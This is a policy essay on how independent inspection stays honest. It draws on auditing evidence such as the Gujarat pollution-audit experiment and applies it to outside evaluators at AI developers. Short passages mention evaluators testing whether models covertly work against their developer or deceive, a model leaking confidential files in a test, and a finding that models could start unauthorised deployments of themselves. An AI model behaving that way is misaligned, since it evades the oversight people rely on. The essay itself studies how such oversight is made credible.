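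Choosing the question may be the hardest route for readers to notice. Suppose a developer asks an evaluator whether its model can help an amateur make a known poison. The evaluator tests this carefully and answers no, but the developer's own staff are worried that the model could help an expert design a new one. The published opinion would be accurate but would omit the main danger. Reducing the evaluator's time is easier to detect if the evaluator states how many days it had.

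A developer can also shop for a better opinion by keeping its current evaluator, like the companies that kept their auditors in the study by Choi and colleagues. If an evaluator has given it three mild reports in a row, the developer may rehire that evaluator because the work was good or because it expects another mild report. An outsider can't tell which from the length of the relationship.

Researchers cannot yet apply Lennox's method to AI. It needs thousands of opinions, including many from clients that changed evaluators, and a public record of each model's features from which to predict the missing opinions. Researchers could more easily measure the opportunity for shopping by giving several evaluators the same checkpoint, the same question and the same number of days. The more the evaluators disagreed, the more a developer could gain by choosing between them, as with ratings of complex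 bonds.

### Good reasons to change or add evaluators

Most auditor changes in Lennox's American study were not opinion shopping by his definition, and an AI developer can also have ordinary reasons to change evaluators. The old evaluator may have no staff free before the planned release, or its tests may have become too easy for new models. A group good at detecting deception may know little about viruses, so a developer should probably hire someone else to assess biological risks.

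Expertise seems to matter even when a company moves its audit to another office of the same firm. Chen, Francis and Hou's *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2017) found that American companies avoided going-concern opinions by doing this. The Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* reports the researchers' conclusion that the moves, though they look like shopping, had more to do with producing better financial information than with hiding bad news. Clients tended to move to larger offices with relevant expertise. A specialist may see that a drug company's losses are normal for its stage of research, where a general auditor would see a company about to fail.

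A developer may also honestly believe that an evaluator is wrong. Suppose an evaluator objects to a model because it sent confidential files to a stranger during a test, and the developer finds that the test's instructions had told the model to send them. The developer could sensibly ask another evaluator to repeat the test with corrected instructions. It would look much more like shopping if the developer withheld the original objection from the new evaluator, asked a narrower question and published only the second answer.

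## Which rules have made paid inspectors report more truthfully?

The rules with the best evidence were tested in an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Researchers and the state regulator stopped industrial plants from choosing their own auditors, paid the auditors from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. False reports that plants had met pollution limits fell by about 80%. The evidence on rules for financial auditors is weaker. Public inspection seems to make auditors more willing to give bad news, and independent audit committees seem to protect them from dismissal, but there is little sign that compulsory rotation helps.

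### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), plants paid about $480 on average for an audit that would have cost about $800 to do properly at a typical plant. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

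The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept it.
2. **Payment from a central pool.** Auditors received a flat $900 per plant in the first year, whatever they reported. The money came from a fund raised for the study.
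3. **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges, who never audited plants of this kind themselves, returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. **Incentive pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per plant, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

To measure accuracy, the researchers subtracted the re-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the re-checks for that pollutant. If an auditor reported 35 parts per million of sulphur dioxide, the re-check found 89, and the standard deviation was 108, the score would be (35 − 89) / 108, or −0.5. The researchers averaged the scores for water and for air separately, then averaged the two. An auditor with a score of zero was right on average, though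 an understatement for one pollutant could cancel an overstatement for another.

Late in the second year, the same colleges also re-checked some plants still audited under the old system, so the researchers could compare how truthfully auditors reported under each system.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the re-check | 55.7% | 61.5% |
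| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Auditors under the old system seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention. For soot and other airborne particles, they reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the re-checks, only 19% fell in that range and 59% were above the limit. The new system did not end this completely, since auditors still reported 39% of readings in that range, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

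Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in 2010. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new system, in which clients did not choose their auditors. The improvement therefore came from the same firms reporting differently, not from replacing bad firms with good ones.

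About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. This result is less certain than the one on false reports. The reduction came mostly from water pollution, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if one caps the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

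Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the electricity. When readings were less than one and a half times the limit, under 10% were. If the regulator had ignored bad reports, plants would have had little reason to clean up, even with truthful auditors.

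### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues considered the sample too small to test the changes separately, and argue that some would do little alone. An auditor paid a higher fee could still invent the readings. A re-check might catch some false reports, but auditors known for leniency would still get business if plants chose their own auditors. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

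Incentive pay began a year after the other changes, and the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped at that point by 0.26 standard deviations relative to existing trends. This suggests that incentive pay made auditors more accurate, but the researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of that year, so the pay was not the only change.

The evidence on re-checks is more tentative. Under the old system, auditors became more accurate at other plants if their work had recently had a surprise re-check, apparently because they realised that someone might check them there too.

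Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the results. Taking real measurements cost an auditor about $520 more per plant than inventing them, while the average fee rose by only about $420. An auditor who took the higher fee and kept inventing readings would have earned more, at least until someone checked the readings.

The old system had several safeguards that reformers usually recommend. Auditors needed professional qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Auditors still wrongly passed 29% of readings. This is evidence that certification, rotation and the threat of punishment can fail together if clients choose the auditor and nobody repeats the work.

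It is harder to say how well the package would work for financial audits. A second person cannot measure whether doubt about a company's survival was "substantial" the way they can remeasure the smoke from a boiler ten days later. They could still test much of the work behind an opinion, for instance by checking the auditor's record of a loan agreement against the agreement itself. Financial auditors also need time to learn a client's business, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

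### From experiment to law

Gujarat's regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015. According to 3ie, which supported the research, the new scheme included random assignment, a fixed fee and re-checks by academic auditors. 3ie does not mention the accuracy bonus. Software now picks each plant's auditor, so neither the regulator's staff nor the auditors can influence the choice, and the plants pay the fixed fee themselves.

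Neither J-PAL nor 3ie gives new measurements of how truthful auditors have been since then. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect might weaken over time, for example if re-checkers began to collude with auditors. They tentatively estimated that the experiment produced benefits of $7,300 per plant at a cost of $1,300, but this relied on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require auditors to be assigned to projects at random. The rules also bar auditors from checking their own earlier work or having a financial interest in the project. They leave audit fees to separate guidelines, so they do not guarantee that auditors will be paid enough to do the work. They also refer to audits undertaken "upon assignment by the project proponent", which could let companies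 keep choosing their auditors for some purposes.

*The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by two Indian law students in Law and Other Things, criticises the rules because they do not require anyone to publish the audits, and because a government official's report overrides an auditor's if the two conflict. The first criticism would seem stronger to a local resident. The second seems weaker to me, because an official who re-checks a plant needs some way to correct a false audit.

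### Protecting auditors from dismissal

Financial auditing usually protects auditors by taking the decision to dismiss them away from managers. In 2003, Joseph Carcello and Terry Neal published a study of American companies that had just received a first going-concern opinion. A company was less likely to dismiss its auditor afterwards if more of its audit committee members were independent, and if the members had more experience of corporate governance and owned less of its stock. Carcello and Neal had earlier found that auditors gave distressed companies fewer going-concern opinions when more committee members had ties to the company.

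Both studies compare companies that picked their own directors. A company with honest managers may appoint independent directors and also put up with a frank auditor, even if the directors do nothing to protect the auditor. The results are consistent with independent committees helping, but they are much weaker evidence than random assignment would provide.

An audit committee also needs the power to stop a company from dismissing its auditor. In the late 1990s, most American auditor dismissals that looked like opinion shopping went ahead without the committee's approval. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the audit committees of listed companies that power and required every committee member to be independent.

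Research on the years since then finds no link between a committee's accounting expertise, or its other characteristics, and how likely the auditor is to issue a going-concern opinion or be dismissed after issuing one. This may be because the law left few differences between committees to compare. Companies whose committees had more accounting expertise did tend to receive fewer false alarms, which suggests that committees can not only protect auditors but also help them judge a company's prospects.

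### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB inspects the auditors of American public companies by examining the work behind a selection of their audits. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and smaller firms at least every three years. *Are PCAOB-Identified Audit Deficiencies Associated with a Change in Reporting Decisions* (2011) found that smaller firms in which inspectors had identified deficiencies were more likely to warn distressed clients after the inspection than before it. It found only limited evidence of a change at smaller firms with clean inspections, so a general shift towards caution probably does not explain the result.

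Inspections also affect auditors' opinions on companies' internal controls. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) compares audit firms in which inspectors found different rates of deficiencies, and follows the same firms over time. When inspectors criticised more of a firm's work on internal controls, the firm later issued more adverse opinions, even though these can increase an auditor's risk of dismissal. Some of the extra adverse opinions were justified, because they went to companies whose accounts also proved to be wrong.

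Some governments have prohibited the PCAOB from inspecting auditors in their countries, so foreign auditors it can inspect can be compared with those it cannot. After inspections began, auditors that the PCAOB could inspect gave going-concern opinions and reported serious weaknesses in controls more often than the others. The two groups had not differed noticeably before. This is fairly good evidence that the prospect of an inspection changes what auditors report, though countries that admit inspectors may have tightened other rules at the same time.

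More going-concern warnings do not necessarily mean better audits. Aobdia found in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* that PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find deficiencies in audits that ended in a going-concern opinion. Some auditors may treat the warning as a kind of disclaimer and do less work on the rest of the audit. An inspector who rewards warnings could therefore get more of them without making them more accurate. The Gujarat bonus instead rewarded agreement with a second measurement.

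Inspections can also fail if auditors know what the inspectors will examine. In 2019, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined KPMG $50 million after staff used stolen PCAOB information to revise audit files before inspections. The Gujarat re-checkers avoided this problem by arriving unannounced.

Publishing the results also lets clients react. Clients of small American audit firms were more likely to leave if inspectors had found accounting errors in the firm's audits, and they tended to choose firms without such findings. But some companies want a weak auditor. The American Accounting Association reports that audit firms that often accept opinion shoppers tend to do poorer audits for their other clients too. Inspectors could look first at firms that take on many companies soon after another auditor has warned them.

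### Compulsory rotation

Compulsory rotation requires a company to change its audit firm after a fixed number of years. An auditor who will lose the client anyway has less to gain by pleasing it, and the next auditor may discover what the last one overlooked. Three former SEC chairmen supported the idea when Congress was preparing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Congress did not adopt it. The European Union adopted rotation in 2014, with a basic limit of ten years for listed companies, banks and insurers.

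A 1988 Spanish law required auditor rotation by limiting engagements to nine years, but parliament dropped the limit in 1995. Emiliano Ruiz-Barbadillo and two colleagues compared audit opinions on distressed Spanish companies before and after the change. They found no evidence that auditors had been more willing to give going-concern opinions while the limit applied.

This is weaker evidence against rotation than it may appear, because no auditor appointed under the 1988 law could have reached the nine-year limit by 1995. The study tests the effect of expecting to lose a client, and for most auditors that loss was years away. It cannot show what a new auditor would have found after a forced change.

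Researchers have also compared new and long-serving auditors in countries without compulsory rotation. In the United States, auditors were more likely to miss a coming bankruptcy in their first few years with a client. Opponents of rotation conclude that forced changes would lead to more missed failures. But some companies that change auditors voluntarily are in trouble or shopping for a better opinion, so their new auditors might do badly even if inexperience with the client caused no errors. Forced changes would also involve healthy companies with nothing to hide.

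In Gujarat, the three-year limit ended each auditor's relationship with a plant, but plants still chose the next auditor. An audit firm about to lose one plant could win another by being known as lenient. Rotation may work better if someone other than the client picks the replacement.

### Naming the partner

Since 31 January 2017, American audit firms have had to name the partner in charge of each public company's audit. The PCAOB hoped that partners would take more care if their own reputations were at stake. The large firms feared lawsuits against individuals and opposed earlier plans to put the partner's signature or name in the audit report. The PCAOB instead has firms name the partner on a separate form, which it publishes in a searchable database.

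Abbott, Boland and colleagues, in *What's in a Name?*, studied 1,984 company-years around the change, all from financially distressed companies that had not already received a warning. Big Four partners gave fewer first warnings after the change, and auditors also missed fewer failures. Abbott and colleagues had expected fear of lawsuits to make partners warn more often. They think partners were instead trying to build a reputation for accuracy. They found no change in warnings at smaller firms, where clients often knew the partner's name already.

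Fewer warnings together with fewer missed failures would be a real improvement, but the rule applied to the whole country at once, so a change in the economy between the two years could have affected both figures. At about the same time, a new accounting standard also required managers to assess going-concern doubts themselves, although Abbott and colleagues got similar results when they allowed for it.

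Other research on naming partners is mixed. Abbott and colleagues describe one study with separate comparison groups that found no significant effect on the quality of companies' accounts, and another that found an improvement in the first year. In one laboratory experiment, named partners reported more accurately, but in another, naming partners weakened their sense of commitment to the public and made them more willing to accept aggressive accounting. Sixteen of the world's twenty largest stock markets are in countries that identify partners in some form, although the benefits remain uncertain.

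### Two rules against opinion shopping

American regulators have two rules that make shopping harder to hide. The first applies when a public company changes auditor. As the SEC's rules stood in 2025, the company had four business days to report the change under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form for important company news. It had to state:

- whether the auditor resigned, declined to continue or was dismissed
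- whether either of the auditor's last two annual reports contained an adverse or qualified opinion, a disclaimer, or a modification for uncertainty
- whether the board or audit committee approved the change
- any disagreement over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit in that period that could have led the auditor to mention it in its report

The company must also ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees with this account, and must publish the letter. If the company consulted the new auditor beforehand about the opinion it might give, the company may have to disclose that too.

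A company can avoid some of this disclosure by dismissing its auditor early. If the auditor has not yet reached a view on whether the company will survive, there may be no disagreement to report. The company also does not have to give its reason for the change. Companies evidently continued to shop for favorable opinions under earlier versions of these disclosure rules, though they may have done so less than they would have without them.

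The second rule is the PCAOB's *AS 6105*, which covers accountants whom a company asks for a second opinion. Suppose a shipping company's auditor plans to state substantial doubt about whether the company can stay in business, and the company asks another firm what opinion it would give. Before advising on the type of opinion, the other firm must ask the company for permission to consult the current auditor, and then do so. It can then learn the relevant facts, including whether the auditor disagrees with management and why. This stops the company from telling each firm only the facts that suit it.

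The rule does not require the two firms to agree, so a lenient firm can reject the other's objection. The rule is a sensible and inexpensive precaution, but its effect is hard to measure because the consultations normally leave no public record, and there is no good evidence on how much opinion shopping it prevents.

### The plan to assign credit-rating agencies

In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a plan much like the one in Gujarat. Under the plan, proposed by Senator Al Franken, a board overseen by the SEC would choose the agency that gave a complex bond its first rating. The issuer would still pay and could buy further ratings, but it could no longer hide the first agency's view by choosing another.

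Duflo and colleagues cite evidence of the problem Franken wanted to solve. In one comparison, an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors rated the same companies. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Opponents argued that agencies would have less reason to compete on quality if a board assigned them work, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for one the government had approved. The first objection is weaker if the board gives more work to agencies with accurate records, as the Gujarat researchers paid accurate auditors more. But a bond may take years to default, so the board would learn about an agency's accuracy far more slowly than the researchers learned about an auditor's.

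The final Dodd-Frank Act only told the SEC to study the plan and then create an assignment system if it considered one necessary or appropriate. SEC staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC's main new rules for rating agencies, adopted in August 2014, did not include an assignment system, so the United States never learned whether assigned ratings would have been more accurate.

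In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, had reached an agreement on a more modest reform, under which rating agencies would be paid upfront. An agency would then receive something for its work even if its preliminary view was unwelcome, but the issuer could still choose which rating to publish.

### Ranking the rules

| Rule | Best evidence | Case that it makes reports more truthful |
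|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled pay, re-checks and accuracy bonus together | Randomised experiment on 473 plants | Strong for the package, uncertain for each part |
| Public inspection of auditors | Comparisons between firms and over time | Moderate; auditors give more bad news, but not always more accurately |
| Independent audit committees | Comparisons between companies | Moderate for fewer dismissals, weaker for truthful opinions |
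| Naming the partner | Comparison before and after 2017, and laboratory experiments | Weak and mixed |
| Disclosing an auditor's departure | Shopping continued under the rule | Weak |
| Consulting the current auditor | No direct test | Plausible but unmeasured |
| Compulsory rotation | No effect on warnings in Spain; false reports in Gujarat despite a three-year limit | Weak, with some evidence against |
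| Assigned credit ratings | Never tried | Indirect support from Gujarat |

Most of the rules in the lower half of the table are there because they haven't been tested well. Weak evidence may be enough to justify a rule that imposes little burden, such as consulting the current auditor. Compulsory rotation needs better evidence, because each forced change makes an auditor start again with an unfamiliar client.

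### What needs a regulator?

Most AI evaluators work under private contracts, which can include several of these protections. The contract can name the person in charge, fix the fee in advance and require the client to pay in full even if the client ends the work early. It can also allow the inspector to announce its departure, explain any disagreement and speak freely to its replacement. The contract can provide for re-checks too, as long as the client does not choose who does them.

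A contract binds only those who sign it, so a client that plans to shop for an opinion can refuse these terms and look for an inspector who does not insist on them. Inspectors could resist this by all demanding the same terms, but an inspector short of work would be tempted to drop them.

Random assignment is harder to arrange privately, because a group of clients must give up their choice of inspector. An industry association could run a common pool, collecting the fees and assigning inspectors at random. But the clients with the most to hide would have the most reason to stay out, and any member could leave after a bad report. Even in Gujarat, where a plant could lose its water and electricity for failing to submit an audit, around 30% of the plants in the experiment filed no report in a given year. Some of them said the requirement did not apply to them.

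Checking inspectors' work also works best when backed by legal powers. An association can examine its members' files and expel those that do poor work, but a regulator can demand files from firms that would never have joined and ban them from the market. These powers help only if the regulator uses them. Gujarat's regulator could strike off dishonest auditors long before the experiment, but it gave their reports little more than a formal review because it did not believe them.

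## What do current agreements with AI evaluators guarantee?

As of December 2026, some evaluators can publish an unwelcome conclusion, but no published agreement requires a developer to act on one. METR can publish its view of the risks at Anthropic without the company's permission. OpenAI's outside assessors have narrower access, and at least one is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. California and New York do not require developers to get an outside opinion before a release. The European Union's code of practice calls for outside testing but lets the developer decide whether to release.

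### From written approval to embedded evaluators

A year earlier, evaluators needed more permissions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from its contracts for pre-release testing. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Their results and the terms of the agreement were both confidential, so a tester could not freely tell readers what restrictions it had worked under. OpenAI offered all its testers payment in money or free use of its models, which some declined, and said that payment never depended on the results.

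One agreement excerpt let researchers publish results from the public version of a model without approval, but by then the developer had already decided to release the model.

In September 2026, several developers promised to host embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give such a team ongoing access. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same.

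### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive this access. The team has six members, with company hardware and office space, and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. These details come from a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, which also describes three levels of access for outside evaluators:

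| Level | What the evaluator sees | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whatever Anthropic chooses to provide for a narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than at level 1 | Its findings, without approval, after any redactions in agreed categories |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what an employee sees | The same as at level 2 |

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models from METR. It argues that architectural details are rarely needed to assess risk and would do a lot of damage if they leaked, but it can approve exceptions. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. The team must not share what it learns with the rest of METR.

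Anthropic cannot block a report, but it can remove information in the agreed categories, such as confidential intellectual property, and it makes the final decision on which passages fall into them. METR is allowed to tell readers what access it had. If Anthropic interpreted a category too broadly in order to remove an awkward finding, readers would depend on METR to tell them that something was missing.

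Developers can redact much of the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusions even when the evaluator is free to publish those conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to list the important kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers can learn what METR thinks but cannot check much of its reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, whereas the terms it had announced three weeks earlier limited redactions to agreed categories. It is unclear whether those October terms applied to this assessment.

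METR still published a disagreement in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This objection is more serious than a complaint about the quality of the evidence, because a developer's safety policy depends on such thresholds.

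Another METR review, published on 20 October, fell under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, according to 春夏冬, although the review was fairly harsh. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. It did not trust Anthropic's methods to detect a high risk reliably. Developers evidently do not always veto criticism, though any review they did veto would have stayed private.

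Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. When SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological section of an earlier risk report, it received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. Anthropic could still veto or redact the review. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations, and Accenture's other business with Anthropic creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic says it would rather have a pooled fund or the government pay evaluators, but neither arrangement exists yet.

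*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, and one reason it gives is that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. The terms Anthropic announced a month later do not refute this argument. Anthropic calls the arrangement voluntary and has not said what happens if it ends the arrangement early. Expelling METR after a critical report would embarrass the company, which gives METR some protection, but that protection would be weaker if METR could not explain why it had left.

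### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI set out what it wanted from outside assessors in a document built around the safety case, a structured argument that the developer is adequately managing the risks of an activity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence supports the safety case, whether staff kept to its conditions, and whether training rewards deception. It also wants them to attack its safeguards with partial knowledge of how they work. Lama Ahmad, who wrote the document, says assessors should be able to "challenge our assumptions" and reach their own conclusions.

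Under these principles, developers get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and can request redactions. This makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but works less well for an objection to a release. Suppose an assessor finds on 1 March that a filter fails, the developer has 60 days to respond, and the model goes on sale on 15 March. Customers would not learn of the objection until the end of April.

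OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors, each with its own subject:

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second test of its monitoring systems planned |
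| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually complete account of the pilot's terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will work on site for six weeks from early December. It can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their unedited reasoning. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

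Transluce controls the text of its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outside opinions are probably most valuable for these internal models, but if Transluce discovered that one was lying to OpenAI's engineers, it could tell the company but not the public. Its complete findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

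Transluce has some ways to resist pressure. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. OpenAI can still refuse requests for access, but Transluce will publish the refused requests and explain how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions it worked under an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under that rule, Apollo could probably publish its advice on Claude Opus 4, but it might have to remove the evidence behind it.

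Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it control over one of an embedded evaluator's best sources. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If no log survives and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that it asked for confirmation and did not get it.

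Goodfire is a different kind of assessor because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is a good sign, but a company that might later sell itself to a developer has a financial reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

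### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers the assessors credible, but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of pledges by AI companies, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He suspects that OpenAI is retreating from the stronger promise, but hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

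He is right about the access. Transluce states that its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee worried about safety may well keep quiet on those terms, especially after OpenAI dismissed the three researchers.

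OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to talk to more employees. Ahmad said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Starting small is reasonable for a company that has never hosted outsiders in this way. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Nothing published commits OpenAI to a date for the access that Altman promised.

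### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other four large American developers have no known published embedding agreements. The heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI supported embedded evaluation on social media in September, but their posts do not guarantee anything.

Google DeepMind and Meta did take part in METR's four-company exercise in early 2026. METR could read the internal models' unedited reasoning and received information about how each company used and monitored AI. It designed the exercise to recur periodically instead of following public releases, a schedule better suited to internal models. Under these terms, METR could publish unwelcome results. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the main one was that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised deployments of their own.

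The table compares this exercise with the two embedding agreements for which the most detail is public.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | METR's four-company exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each team member | METR ran the exercise; companies chose to join |
| Who pays | METR takes no money from AI companies | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | METR takes no money from AI companies |
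| What it can see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, with listed exclusions | A handful of models, selected tests and records | Internal models and non-public information on their use |
| Who controls publication | METR, but Anthropic decides what falls within the agreed redactions | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models | METR, but companies approved the non-public information |
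| What happens on termination | Not stated | Ends after six weeks; early termination not stated | Companies could withdraw without the public knowing |
| May it say that a model should not be deployed? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of these terms forbids an adverse deployment opinion. METR can publish its conclusions about risk at Anthropic, and nothing suggests that it could not publish a recommendation against releasing a model. But an unwritten right to do so is harder to rely on a few days before a launch. The published terms also do not require the developer to request an opinion, wait for it, or respond to it.

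### The Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter listing five conditions that embedded evaluation should meet to be credible. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
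|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | Largely met | Largely met for Transluce, doubtful for Goodfire |
| Several organisations with different expertise | Not yet; only METR has full access | Met |
| Public methods and findings, with narrow and temporary redactions | Partly met | Partly met, with wider redactions |
| Protection from retaliation | Not stated | Not stated |
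| Access like that of highly privileged employees | Nearly met | Not met |

OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the number of evaluators. Apollo, METR and Transluce will all look for deceptive behaviour at OpenAI in different ways. At Anthropic, if METR has a blind spot, no other evaluator has enough access to notice. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators with METR's level of access.

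Neither company meets the letter's standard for redactions. The letter would allow them only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Transluce's agreement also allows redaction of "other non-public information", which could include almost anything that makes an embedded evaluation worth doing. Under the letter, evaluators would also have prompt, unfiltered contact with the board. Transluce can reach the board's safety committee, but it first has to raise a dispute with its contact at OpenAI and then escalate it.

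Protection from retaliation matters most to an evaluator with bad news. The forum wants evaluators to have safeguards against vindictive lawsuits and to keep their funding after an unflattering report. METR's donations already provide such funding, but no published term stops a developer from declining to renew an agreement because it disliked the last report.

Short agreements make it easier for a developer to stop working with an evaluator. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce lasts six weeks and its agreement with Apollo lasts four months, so OpenAI could let either lapse without dismissing the evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every three months.

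### What law and public commitments add

| Instrument | Is an outside opinion required? | Does an adverse one have legal effect? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Companies pledge to work with outside evaluators | None stated |
| California's SB 53 | No | No direct effect |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No direct effect |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Outside testing usually is, for companies that signed | No automatic effect, but regulators may act on it |
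| California's SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | No, certification would be voluntary | Only the loss of a legal defence |

Anthropic describes the Accord as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As described, the pledge does not require a company to obtain an opinion before a release. If OpenAI is right that its November agreements fulfil its promises, a company can keep the pledge with a few short reviews on narrow subjects.

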